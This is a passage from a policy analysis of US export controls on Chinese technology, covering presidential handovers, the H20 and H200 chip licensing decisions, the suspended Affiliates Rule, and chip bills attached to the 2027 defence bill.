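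Biden's order also caused some confusion. An American pension fund that held shares in both SMIC and Xiaomi would have had to sell both under Trump's amended order. After the March ruling, the fund could keep its Xiaomi shares. Biden's order allowed it to sell its SMIC shares until 3 June 2022. Covington thought the fund would then have to hold any it had left indefinitely, unless the government changed the order.

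Luokung agreed to drop its lawsuit that month because Americans could buy its shares again (Law360, *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, 2021).

### TikTok, WeChat and the supply chain rule

Trump issued his orders against the video app TikTok and the messaging app WeChat in August 2020, three months before the election, so they were not late measures. He issued a similar order against eight more Chinese apps two weeks before leaving office.

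All three relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president block transactions during a declared emergency but protects personal messages and the exchange of information. On 27 September 2020 a judge in Washington suspended the ban on new TikTok downloads, finding that it probably exceeded those powers. A judge in California had suspended the WeChat restrictions a week earlier because they raised serious questions about users' freedom of speech. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Court Blocks Trump-Era Designation of Xiaomi as a Chinese Military Company* (2021) noted that such defeats had become a pattern by March 2021.

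Biden revoked all three orders on 9 June 2021. In his own order, which the Federal Register (2021) published two days later, he warned that Chinese-controlled apps could capture "vast swaths" of Americans' information and called for "rigorous, evidence-based analysis" of the danger. Commerce had to weigh factors such as who controlled an app, how sensitive its data was and whether independent auditors had checked it, and to recommend further action within 180 days.

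If Commerce found an unacceptable risk, it was to act under another Trump order, issued in May 2019, and the regulations that carried it out. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Rescinds TikTok and WeChat Prohibitions* (2021) also concluded that Biden remained focused on foreign threats to the technology supply chain.

Trump's Commerce Department published those regulations as an interim final rule on 19 January 2021, the day before the handover. They let the commerce secretary review and, if necessary, block deals that bring communications and computing technology from "foreign adversaries", including China, into the United States. The rule was due to take effect on 22 March, and Biden's appointees could have postponed it. A standard 60-day freeze from inauguration day would not have delayed it, because the freeze would have ended on 21 March.

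Keeping the rule committed the new administration to very little. It banned no product and named no company, and nobody yet had a blocked deal to challenge in court. Biden's officials could decide when to use the power that Trump's officials had created on their last full day, if at all. They used it for the connected vehicles rule of January 2025, which banned Chinese car technology. Trump inherited that rule when he returned to office.

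### The cloud customer rule

Trump also signed an order on 19 January 2021 about foreign hackers who rent American servers. It required the Commerce Department to propose, within 180 days, a rule making cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, similar to the "know your customer" checks that banks already have to make.

Commerce published its proposal on 29 January 2024, three years after the order. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that the proposal also included a reporting requirement from Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which applied when foreigners used American cloud services to train large models that could help in cyberattacks. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to identify customers, monitor them and report on them, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities”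 and Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

On 29 April 2024, the last day for comments, the i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the proposed rule and asked the department to reconsider it. Biden left office nearly nine months later without a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's online collection of AI policies, still classed it as a proposal in a summary based on a copy from March 2025. The department does not appear to have finalized it since.

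After returning to office in 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the policy behind the reports on model training. The identity checks still rested on an order Trump had signed himself, yet they made no more visible progress than the reports did. His administration has since taken a different approach. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the November 2026 remote access rule, which requires chip exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. That rule covers chips sent abroad, whereas the cloud proposal was aimed at American companies and the foreigners who rent from them.

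Presidents from both parties supported the cloud proposal, and Trump had directly ordered it, but it was not finished. It would have imposed costs on large American companies, which had time to object because his order required Commerce to ask for comments before issuing a rule.

### What separated the measures Biden kept from those he dropped?

Biden agreed with nearly all of the aims of the measures he inherited, so his agreement does not explain why he kept some and removed others. It does seem to explain why each measure he removed had a successor on the same day. He replaced the investment ban with a longer list of companies, and he sent the Chinese apps to Commerce for review. By contrast, Trump's officials rejected the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on friendly countries, and that rule went 18 months without a successor.

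Biden's decisions match more closely with whether a measure had lost in court. Judges had ruled against the investment ban and the orders on TikTok and WeChat, and by mid-June 2021 Biden had rewritten or revoked them all. He kept the SMIC listing and the supply chain rule, which no judge had ruled against. The order against eight other apps is a partial exception, because Biden revoked it although no court had blocked it, but it shared the weakness of the TikTok order.

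But a measure can lose in court only if someone can challenge it. BIS published one sentence about SMIC's links to the Chinese arms industry, which explained no more than the Defense Department's memo on Xiaomi did. BIS may have had much better evidence in its files, but no judge checked, because the 2018 export control act exempts Entity List decisions from the usual kind of lawsuit. If BIS had put Xiaomi on the Entity List with the same two-page memo, Xiaomi would probably have lost in court.

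The choice of legal tool therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent difference in quality. SMIC was also on the Defense Department's list, which companies could challenge in court, and Biden's officials carried it over to the Treasury's list while dropping 18 others. They evidently thought the case against SMIC would hold up without the protection of export control law.

Timing mattered less than either. Biden kept both measures from Trump's last full day in office and revoked the two that Trump had issued five months earlier. A rushed record seriously weakened the Xiaomi listing, but a court would be unlikely to strike down a chip control written under the 2018 act for that reason.

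## Are chip controls also reversed without a change of president?

Presidents also reverse chip controls in the middle of a term, including controls that their own appointees issued. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license to sell NVIDIA's H20 chip to China, and four months later it began approving sales. That autumn it suspended the Affiliates Rule after six weeks. It kept President Biden's restrictions on the stronger H200 for almost a year and then relaxed them.

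| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | NVIDIA must get a license to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
| August 2025 | BIS grants H20 licenses, and officials expect 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| 29 September 2025 | The Affiliates Rule takes effect | Tighter |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS starts judging H200 applications case by case | Looser |
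| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension to 10 January 2027 | No change |
| 19 November 2026 | The remote access rule takes effect | Tighter |

### The H20 and the 15% share

The H20 fell below the license thresholds, but on 9 April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell the chip to China, to the other arms-embargoed countries or to companies based there. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast it reads stored data) or interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). Officials said the reason was that buyers might use such chips in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April they added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

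NVIDIA (2025) reported in May that it had taken a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips it could not sell and supplies it had committed to buy. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the same quarter.

By August President Trump was offering to allow the sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies that wanted to sell sensitive technology to China, according to Fortune (2025). The government granted licenses for some Chinese customers that month but never put the 15% requirement into a regulation, as NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors. The company warned that any request for a share of revenue could lead to litigation and help competitors without such an arrangement. The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, so a formal charge would probably have drawn a lawsuit.

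The license requirement itself stayed in place. BIS changed only its answer to applications, and it can do that without publishing anything.

The reversal produced very little trade. NVIDIA had not shipped any H20s under the new licenses when it reported its results in late August, according to the company filing quoted by Capital Brief. In the following quarter it sold about $50 million of them, roughly 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter when the license requirement began. Large orders did not come because of geopolitical problems and stronger competition in China, according to a summary of NVIDIA's November 2025 earnings call by VectorShift.

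### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is two generations behind NVIDIA's newest chips but much more powerful than the H20. He wrote that the United States would receive 25%, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). BIS then replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to the conditions described earlier on American supply, volume, customer screening and testing.

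The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the new policy to chips exported from the United States and kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from other countries. NVIDIA's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States on their way to China, and eligible H200s that do so face a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The administration may have chosen a tariff on imports because it avoids the constitutional problem with a charge on exports.

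Applicants also have to name any remote users who are based in, or have owners in, eight countries including China, Russia and Iran. BIS expected the whole change to add only about 100 license applications a year.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the policy, saying controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, had objected within days of Trump's announcement. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Moolenaar (2025) warned that China might get millions of chips that were generations ahead of its own, and asked for the evidence and analysis behind the decision.

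Trade negotiations with China explain the timing of this reversal better than Trump's inauguration does. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that the change followed those talks. By then, his administration had kept the presumption of denial for more than ten months and had tightened the rules on a weaker chip. The reversal did loosen a control from the Biden years, so it could also be counted as a late effect of the 2025 handover.

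### What BIS approved and what NVIDIA shipped

License applications are normally confidential, but the 2018 export control act lets senior members of the committees that oversee BIS demand them. Two Democrats, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, used that power in December 2025 to request records of the planned chip sales, according to Meeks's office. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, published license records on 19 November 2026.

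The released license records were the most detailed disclosure in the act's history, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered the H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists buyers that account for 572,000 of them.

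| Chinese buyer | NVIDIA chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through a subsidiary |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped ordinary licenses for a country such as Poland at roughly 50,000 H200s over three years. BIS approved more than 17 times as many chips for China in six months.

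Four of the buyers (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD) are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to the Chinese military. Their 272,000 chips make up 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The department replied that its licensing followed the January rule, which added significant security requirements.

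Far fewer chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. In February a Commerce official told Congress that NVIDIA had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The committee's tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the sales "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told the Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026), a brief from FDD, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, argued that even small sales were dangerous.

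According to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026), NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data centre chips, a generation that includes the H200 and the H20, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping them, and its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, gave no reason.

The Chinese government was also delaying the trade. It did not want to rely more on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, two people told reporters. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

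The stockpile is hard to square with NVIDIA's revenue. An unofficial seller in mainland China was asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s in October 2026, three times the price a year earlier. At the earlier price, each chip and its share of the server cost about $37,500, so the quarter's revenue would cover about this many:

$2.4 billion ÷ $37,500 = 64,000 chips

NVIDIA's own prices may have been lower, but $2.4 billion would cover the whole stockpile only if the company had charged $4,000 a chip. Either Hong Kong has fewer chips than the two people believed, or NVIDIA recorded most of those sales at another time or has not recorded them yet.

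### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

Before September 2025, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not listed, because the two were legally separate. BIS closed that route with the Affiliates Rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, which also restricts companies at least 50% owned by listed companies. Ownership through intermediaries counts towards the 50%, as do the combined stakes of several listed owners. If one listed Chinese company owns 35% of a Malaysian electronics dealer and another owns 15%, the dealer is restricted.

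The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 with one day's notice, and exporters had to find out who owned their customers. It subjected tens of thousands of companies to restrictions, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026). The next month China announced new controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China supplies most of the world's rare earths.

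At a summit in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, the two governments agreed a truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earths and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule (Mondaq, 2026). The rule had been in force for six weeks when the suspension began on 10 November. Under the text BIS published in the Federal Register, the suspension would end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it.

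The truce was due to expire a day later. On 23 September 2026, after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent announced that it would run until 10 January 2027. Bessent said they had met to see whether they could do "a bigger deal" instead of a series of smaller ones, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS moved the rule's date to match but gave no substantive reason of its own, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

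Both of the original dates came one year after the suspension began, so their falling within a week of the American midterm elections on 3 November 2026 need not reflect a political choice. Bessent also announced the new date six weeks before the vote. China's measures follow the same calendar. On 9 November 2026 China extended by two months its own suspensions of tariffs, port fees and export controls on 16 American organisations, Ma (2026) reports in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* for the state-run Global Times. Its pause on the newer rare earth controls also runs to 10 January.

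BIS can extend the suspension again, revise the rule or let it take effect again. National Law Review expects the rule to remain a negotiating tool even if it takes effect in January, so its future is hard to predict. Exporters therefore have to follow the trade talks as well as the Federal Register to know whether to check who owns their customers.

### Leverage or lost credibility?

Supporters of trading controls for concessions can point to Busan. A rule that had existed for a month helped obtain a pause in Chinese restrictions that threatened American manufacturers, and the United States can still bring the rule back. On this view, a control is more useful if China believes the president will lift it in return for something, since China has no reason to bargain over a restriction it expects to be permanent.

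The gain looks smaller given the order of events. China announced its new rare earth controls after the Affiliates Rule, so each government gave up a measure it had adopted within the previous five weeks, and both ended up roughly where they had been in early September. Bloomberg's reporters think China had more of the leverage, writing in *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing's mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors.

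Critics also think that trading away controls weakens the security argument for having them. BIS justified the Affiliates Rule as a way to stop listed companies from getting round restrictions, and those companies can use the same route for at least 14 months while the rule is suspended. A 15% payment also doesn't make a Chinese supercomputer less dangerous. If officials accept money or minerals for lifting a control, companies and allied governments may doubt later claims that a control is essential. Timura and Toussaint, lawyers at Gibson Dunn who advise exporters, say that using controls as bargaining chips departs from past practice.

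The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some members of Congress have raised concerns about Trump negotiating the terms of export controls with China. It also describes a disagreement about whether selling chips is a concession at all. Some people argue that sales strengthen American companies and may make Chinese buyers depend on them, while others think sales fill gaps in China's own technology and give away an American advantage. Someone who holds the first view would have allowed H200 sales without asking for anything in return.

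The remote access rule may be the next test of whether the administration reverses its own chip controls. The administration announced the rule days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. On 23 November, four days after the rule took effect, Trump helped to get Jensen Huang, a vocal opponent of strict chip controls, reinstated as head of NVIDIA. Neither the ministry's threat nor Huang's reinstatement shows that the administration would trade the rule away, but the truce deadline of 10 January falls before the rule's comment period ends and before existing data centres have to comply.

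### The condition of the bureau

BIS has about 500 staff to run controls on goods ranging from aircraft parts to AI chips. Timura and Toussaint describe a difficult first year under the new leadership. Experienced senior officials left or came under pressure to go. The bureau issued fewer and shorter rules and added far fewer names to the Entity List. Staff talked less with companies and coordinated less with allied governments. Applicants waited longer for licenses than at any time in more than 30 years. Enforcement was the exception, with Lutnick promising a "dramatic increase".

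The two lawyers also see an advantage for their clients, because new officials with fewer fixed habits may listen to proposals for simpler rules. But they warn that simpler rules may cover more transactions. The Affiliates Rule covered more, and its burden fell hardest on small and medium-sized companies without large compliance departments.

This probably makes mid-term reversals easier. A short, broad rule affects many companies at once, so it is useful in a negotiation, and BIS can lift it with a single notice. A complicated control that BIS has built with allies over years is harder to bargain away, because the US would have to explain to those governments why they should keep their own versions.

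Slow licensing also tightens a control without anyone deciding to. An exporter who waits six months for permission to supply a factory in Germany may lose the sale, just as if BIS had refused. The remote access rule will add more applications to the queue. That rule, which BIS did not write, is also an exception to the preference for short texts.

### How much of the risk comes from a new president?

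The January 2025 change of president ended the AI Diffusion Rule, whose limits fell mainly on countries other than China. The new administration loosened the controls on China only in the middle of its term, through the H20 licenses, the H200 decision and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. At least for Chinese buyers, mid-term decisions have mattered more than the change of president.

The change of president in 2021 left licensing policy for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC much as it was. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 301 licenses worth almost $103 billion for suppliers of the two companies, both of which were on the Entity List. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported that the bureau issued them under a policy that Trump's officials developed and Biden's continued. In the first three months of 2022, BIS approved another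 $23 billion in licenses for Chinese companies on the list and refused only 8% of applications, according to CNA's *Biden official grilled over $23 billion in tech licenses* (2023). BIS objected that such snapshots are misleading, and approved goods are not always shipped.

Handovers may matter because they bring in a president with different aims. Biden's officials mostly tightened chip controls over four years, so mid-term loosening is not inevitable, and a second Biden term would probably have left the H200 under a presumption of denial. If so, the January 2026 decision was partly a result of the 2024 election, even though it came a year later. The size of the election's effect can't be estimated from only two presidents.

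Unfinished rules depend most on who takes office, because a new administration can drop them out of public view. However, the Trump administration also dropped its own draft replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. For a control already in force, most of the risk of reversal seems to come from the discretion that every president has. An administration can suspend the rule, approve licenses or stop enforcement at any point in its term. Of these risks, only a change of president at an inauguration has a date that exporters know four years ahead.

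## Can Congress make a chip control outlast a president?

Congress can protect a chip control from a new president by writing it into a statute. No president can repeal a statute alone, but the president's appointees still apply it and decide how strictly to enforce it. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing three acts on chips and chipmaking tools as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Their best-known provision would ban selling China chips more advanced than the H200, but it would probably expire before the next president takes office.

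Repealing a statute takes a second statute, which both houses must pass and the president must sign, unless two-thirds of each house override a veto. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. A new president who wants to repeal a chip law therefore needs majority support in the House and usually some votes from the other party in the Senate, whereas BIS can repeal one of its own rules in a day. In 2001, President Clinton wanted to drop most limits on computer exports, but a defence act prevented him.

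A specific law would also make it easier to challenge a license approval in court. The 2018 export control act contains almost nothing that challengers could cite, but if a statute forbade licenses for a defined class of chips, approving one would clearly violate it, and courts can still review such violations. Challengers would have to show that the approval had harmed them. An American company that lost its place in the queue to a Chinese buyer might be able to show this, but a think tank that wanted tighter controls probably could not.

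### What a president can still do

The TikTok law shows how far a president can go in not enforcing a statute. In April 2024 Congress banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025, the day before the change of president. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. On his first day back, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the pause several times during 2025 while his administration arranged a sale.

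Exporters would take a risk by relying on a pause in enforcement. The government usually has five years to bring a case over an export violation, which is longer than a presidential term, so the next administration could penalise shipments made during the pause. A statute can therefore deter companies even when the president isn't enforcing it.

Presidents also reinterpret laws when they sign them. When Trump signed the 2026 defence act, he wrote in *Statement by the President* (2025) that he would read a section on budget requests so that it did not "impair the President's ability to manage the executive branch". He could try the same with a chip law, but his constitutional argument would be weaker because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade.

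Most of a president's freedom under a chip control law comes from how the law is written. Security laws often let the president waive a restriction by certifying that a waiver serves the national interest. Even if a law allows no waiver, officials still have to judge whether a chip meets the definition and whether a buyer meets the conditions. BIS, for example, approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China under a rule with many conditions.

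Giving Congress a vote on each sale adds limited protection. The AI Overwatch Act, as first introduced in the House, would have made the Commerce Department notify committees at least 30 days before approving certain licenses. Congress could then have blocked a license by enacting a joint resolution, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. But the president could veto the resolution, so stopping a sale the president wanted would take two-thirds of both houses. Congress has had a similar power over large arms sales for decades and has never blocked one that way.

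### The three acts in the 2027 defence bill

Congress became interested in writing chip controls into law after the H20 and H200 decisions, which, according to Lawfare, turned security restrictions into "a flexible instrument of trade policy". The defence bill was the obvious vehicle because most successful federal AI legislation since late 2022 has been passed as part of it, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, and Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

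In July, Senate Democrats blocked a motion to open debate on their chamber's version of this year's bill, citing the war with Iran and the level of spending. The motion fell ten votes short of the 60 it needed, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. The House passed its own version that month, almost entirely with Republican votes. That version had no comparable chip provisions, so the three acts came from the Senate's side of the negotiations.

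House and Senate leaders then agreed to attach all three acts to the final package. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, shortly before his committee questioned Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, Eastland reported for Bloomberg the next day. The acts had changed little in the negotiations. The negotiators expected to release the text within days, and both houses still had to pass the bill.

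| Act | What it would require | What the administration would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, and a certification to Congress before Commerce licenses weaker ones | Whether a sale of weaker chips meets the conditions, and whether to approve it |
| Chip Security Act | A way to track the location or check the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Which methods count, and how exporters prove they use them |
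| Match Act | Talks with allies on matching controls for chipmaking tools, then American controls on foreign tools if the talks fail | Whether the talks have succeeded, and which servicing requests to approve |

The AI Overwatch Act's ban starts with Blackwell-class chips, the NVIDIA generation after the H200. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwells, so the act would turn his current policy into law and stop him from trading it away. It would still allow H200 sales, but Commerce would first have to certify to Congress that the sales would not reduce American supply, divert foundry capacity, break existing controls on users or help unauthorised parties rent the chips, according to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Exporters make most of these promises to BIS under the January 2026 rule, but the act would make the department answerable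 for them. It would also bar the department from approving exports in bulk without individual licenses.

The ban's length matters most for a change of president. In July, Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsors the act, described an 18-month ban. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a revised version that would permanently ban both the sales and remote access to the same chips. Eastland later reported a ban of "at least 18 months", which is more likely to be what negotiators agreed. An 18-month ban that began with a signing in late December 2026 would end in late June 2028, almost seven months before the next inauguration. Unless Congress renewed it, the ban would bind only the current president, who already supports it.

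The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling by making chips traceable. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0, according to Axios. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can locate them for government audits. This weakens the industry's objection and means Commerce could satisfy the act largely by approving what NVIDIA already does.

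The Senate version of the Match Act gives Washington 150 days to persuade allies to adopt comparable controls, and allows an extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If the bill were signed in late December, those deadlines would fall in May and August 2027. Commerce would then have to restrict certain foreign equipment, but only if diplomacy was exhausted and further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with an ally could therefore put off the restrictions by deciding that diplomacy was not exhausted.

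The act's main target is ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. The United States and the Netherlands already restrict its most advanced machines, and the act covers a wider range, including older models that use deep ultraviolet light. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, down from 29.1% in 2025. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the act would speed up China's development of rival machines. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said his government was working to stop the act from passing. Earlier drafts would have barred toolmakers from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories, but the agreed version, in a concession to them, allows it with American permission.

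A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January 2026. It would let Commerce license remote access to controlled chips when it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would therefore regulate the renting itself, which the November 2026 rule covers only through the chips. In June a coalition of more than 20 security experts and advocates asked congressional leaders to add the bill to the defence act, along with a duty for American cloud providers to check their customers, according to FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act now contains provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips in foreign data centres. Depending on the final wording, these provisions could settle the doubt about whether BIS had the power to issue its November rule.

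Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the White House added the provisions on foreign data centres. In August the White House had opposed all three acts, Semafor reported. By the second week of November officials had also given technical comments on the Match Act, but had not endorsed any of the acts, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), which sets out the administration's formal objections to the House defence bill, does not mention chip exports. This omission reveals little about the administration's view, because the House text had no chip provisions.

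### Why the GAIN AI Act failed a year earlier

Banks had tried the same approach in 2025. His GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies fill American customers' orders before exporting to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Amazon and Microsoft, both major chip buyers, welcomed changes to the text. The revised bill also exempted certain "trusted" companies from licensing.

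The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act, and in September David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, urged Senate Republicans to drop it. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration feared that the bill would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American technology and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China. In November officials called House Majority Leader Steve Scalise and other lawmakers to ask them to oppose it. According to Banks, NVIDIA spent $5 million lobbying against the bill. MeriTalk reported that negotiators left it out of the final text but kept a provision restricting American investment in Chinese technology.

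The idea became part of a BIS rule in January 2026, when the agency relaxed its policy on the H200 and required that sales to China not delay American orders. Banks says the rule adopted his bill's core principles. But BIS can remove that requirement at any time.

The AI Overwatch Act had an advantage from the start because its ban matched what Trump said he wanted, while the GAIN AI Act would have restricted sales his officials were trying to make. The scandal over Huang's ties to Megaspeed's former head then made NVIDIA a much weaker opponent. On 12 November three Republican House chairmen, Mast, John Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, jointly called for the defence bill to include the Match Act and three other export control bills. Lau and colleagues report that both parties' leaders in the House also backed adding chip restrictions, and that Huang's reinstatement on 23 November helped the campaign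 further. At the December hearing Huang agreed that American companies should get the best chips first, and Banks reminded him that he had called the GAIN AI Act "detrimental" a year earlier.

### Acting before 3 January

Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. Until then the old Congress keeps all its powers, in a period called a lame-duck session. An outgoing majority often hurries to pass bills that it expects the next one to drop. This may be why the House sent Trump an energy permitting bill in early December, which passed by 249 votes to 176 despite opposition from House Democratic leaders (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*).

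It does not fit the chip acts well. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, wants them in the defence bill. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, is a lead sponsor of the Match Act, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, supports all three. If the bills fail in December, the next majority will probably try again, but supporters would lose the work already done.

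Every unfinished bill dies when a Congress ends. Supporters of the chip acts would have to reintroduce them, take them back through committee and pass them in both houses. That includes the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has already passed. The committees, which took months to approve the bills, would have new chairmen. The acts would most naturally be added to the next defence bill, which Congress usually finishes in December, so the delay could be close to a year.

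The new Congress would also face the same president. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 and 67, so they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Attaching the acts to the defence bill makes them harder for Trump to veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump "is going to have to sign" almost anything in the bill because he wants higher military spending and money for the Iran war.

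West is probably right, but Trump has vetoed a defence bill before. In December 2020, after losing the election, he vetoed the bill for 2021 over provisions unrelated to chips. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021, two days before its own term ended.

Trump could also kill the bill without a veto message if it reaches him late in the session. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or reject a bill. If Congress adjourns for good before the ten days end, an unsigned bill dies. This is called a pocket veto, and Congress cannot override it. The defence bill would have to reach Trump by 22 December for the ten days to end before 3 January, and earlier for Congress to have time to override a veto.

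### What permanence cost the satellite makers

A control that is hard to repeal remains so even if it turns out badly. After Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, engineers from the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate the causes. Members of Congress feared that this help had also improved Chinese missiles. In October 1998 the defence act for the following year moved commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's Munitions List, which covers weapons, and only Congress could move them back.

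From March 1999, an American satellite manufacturer needed the State Department's approval to discuss technical details with a French customer, and a minor American part could bring a foreign satellite under American rules. European manufacturers began to design satellites without American parts and used this as a selling point. American-built satellites also stopped flying on Chinese rockets, as Congress had wanted.

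Satellite companies and the law's defenders disagree about how much business it cost. Industry groups most often quoted figures showing the American share of the commercial satellite market falling from about 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. But 1995 was four years before the rules changed, and customers ordered so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts could change the shares substantially. Demand also collapsed with the telecoms crash after 2000, just as European manufacturers were merging and competing harder. Defenders of the law blamed these changes, while companies said foreign buyers had told them they wanted to avoid American licensing. The market share figures cannot settle the argument, but it is hard to explain why European firms spent money replacing American parts unless the law was driving some customers away.

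Undoing the law took 16 years. The Defense and State departments recommended in April 2012 that most commercial satellites return to the Commerce list. Another outgoing Congress put the change in its defence act that December, and President Obama signed it on 2 January 2013, the day before that Congress ended. The agencies then took until November 2014 to move most of the satellites. Congress kept the ban on exporting them to China.

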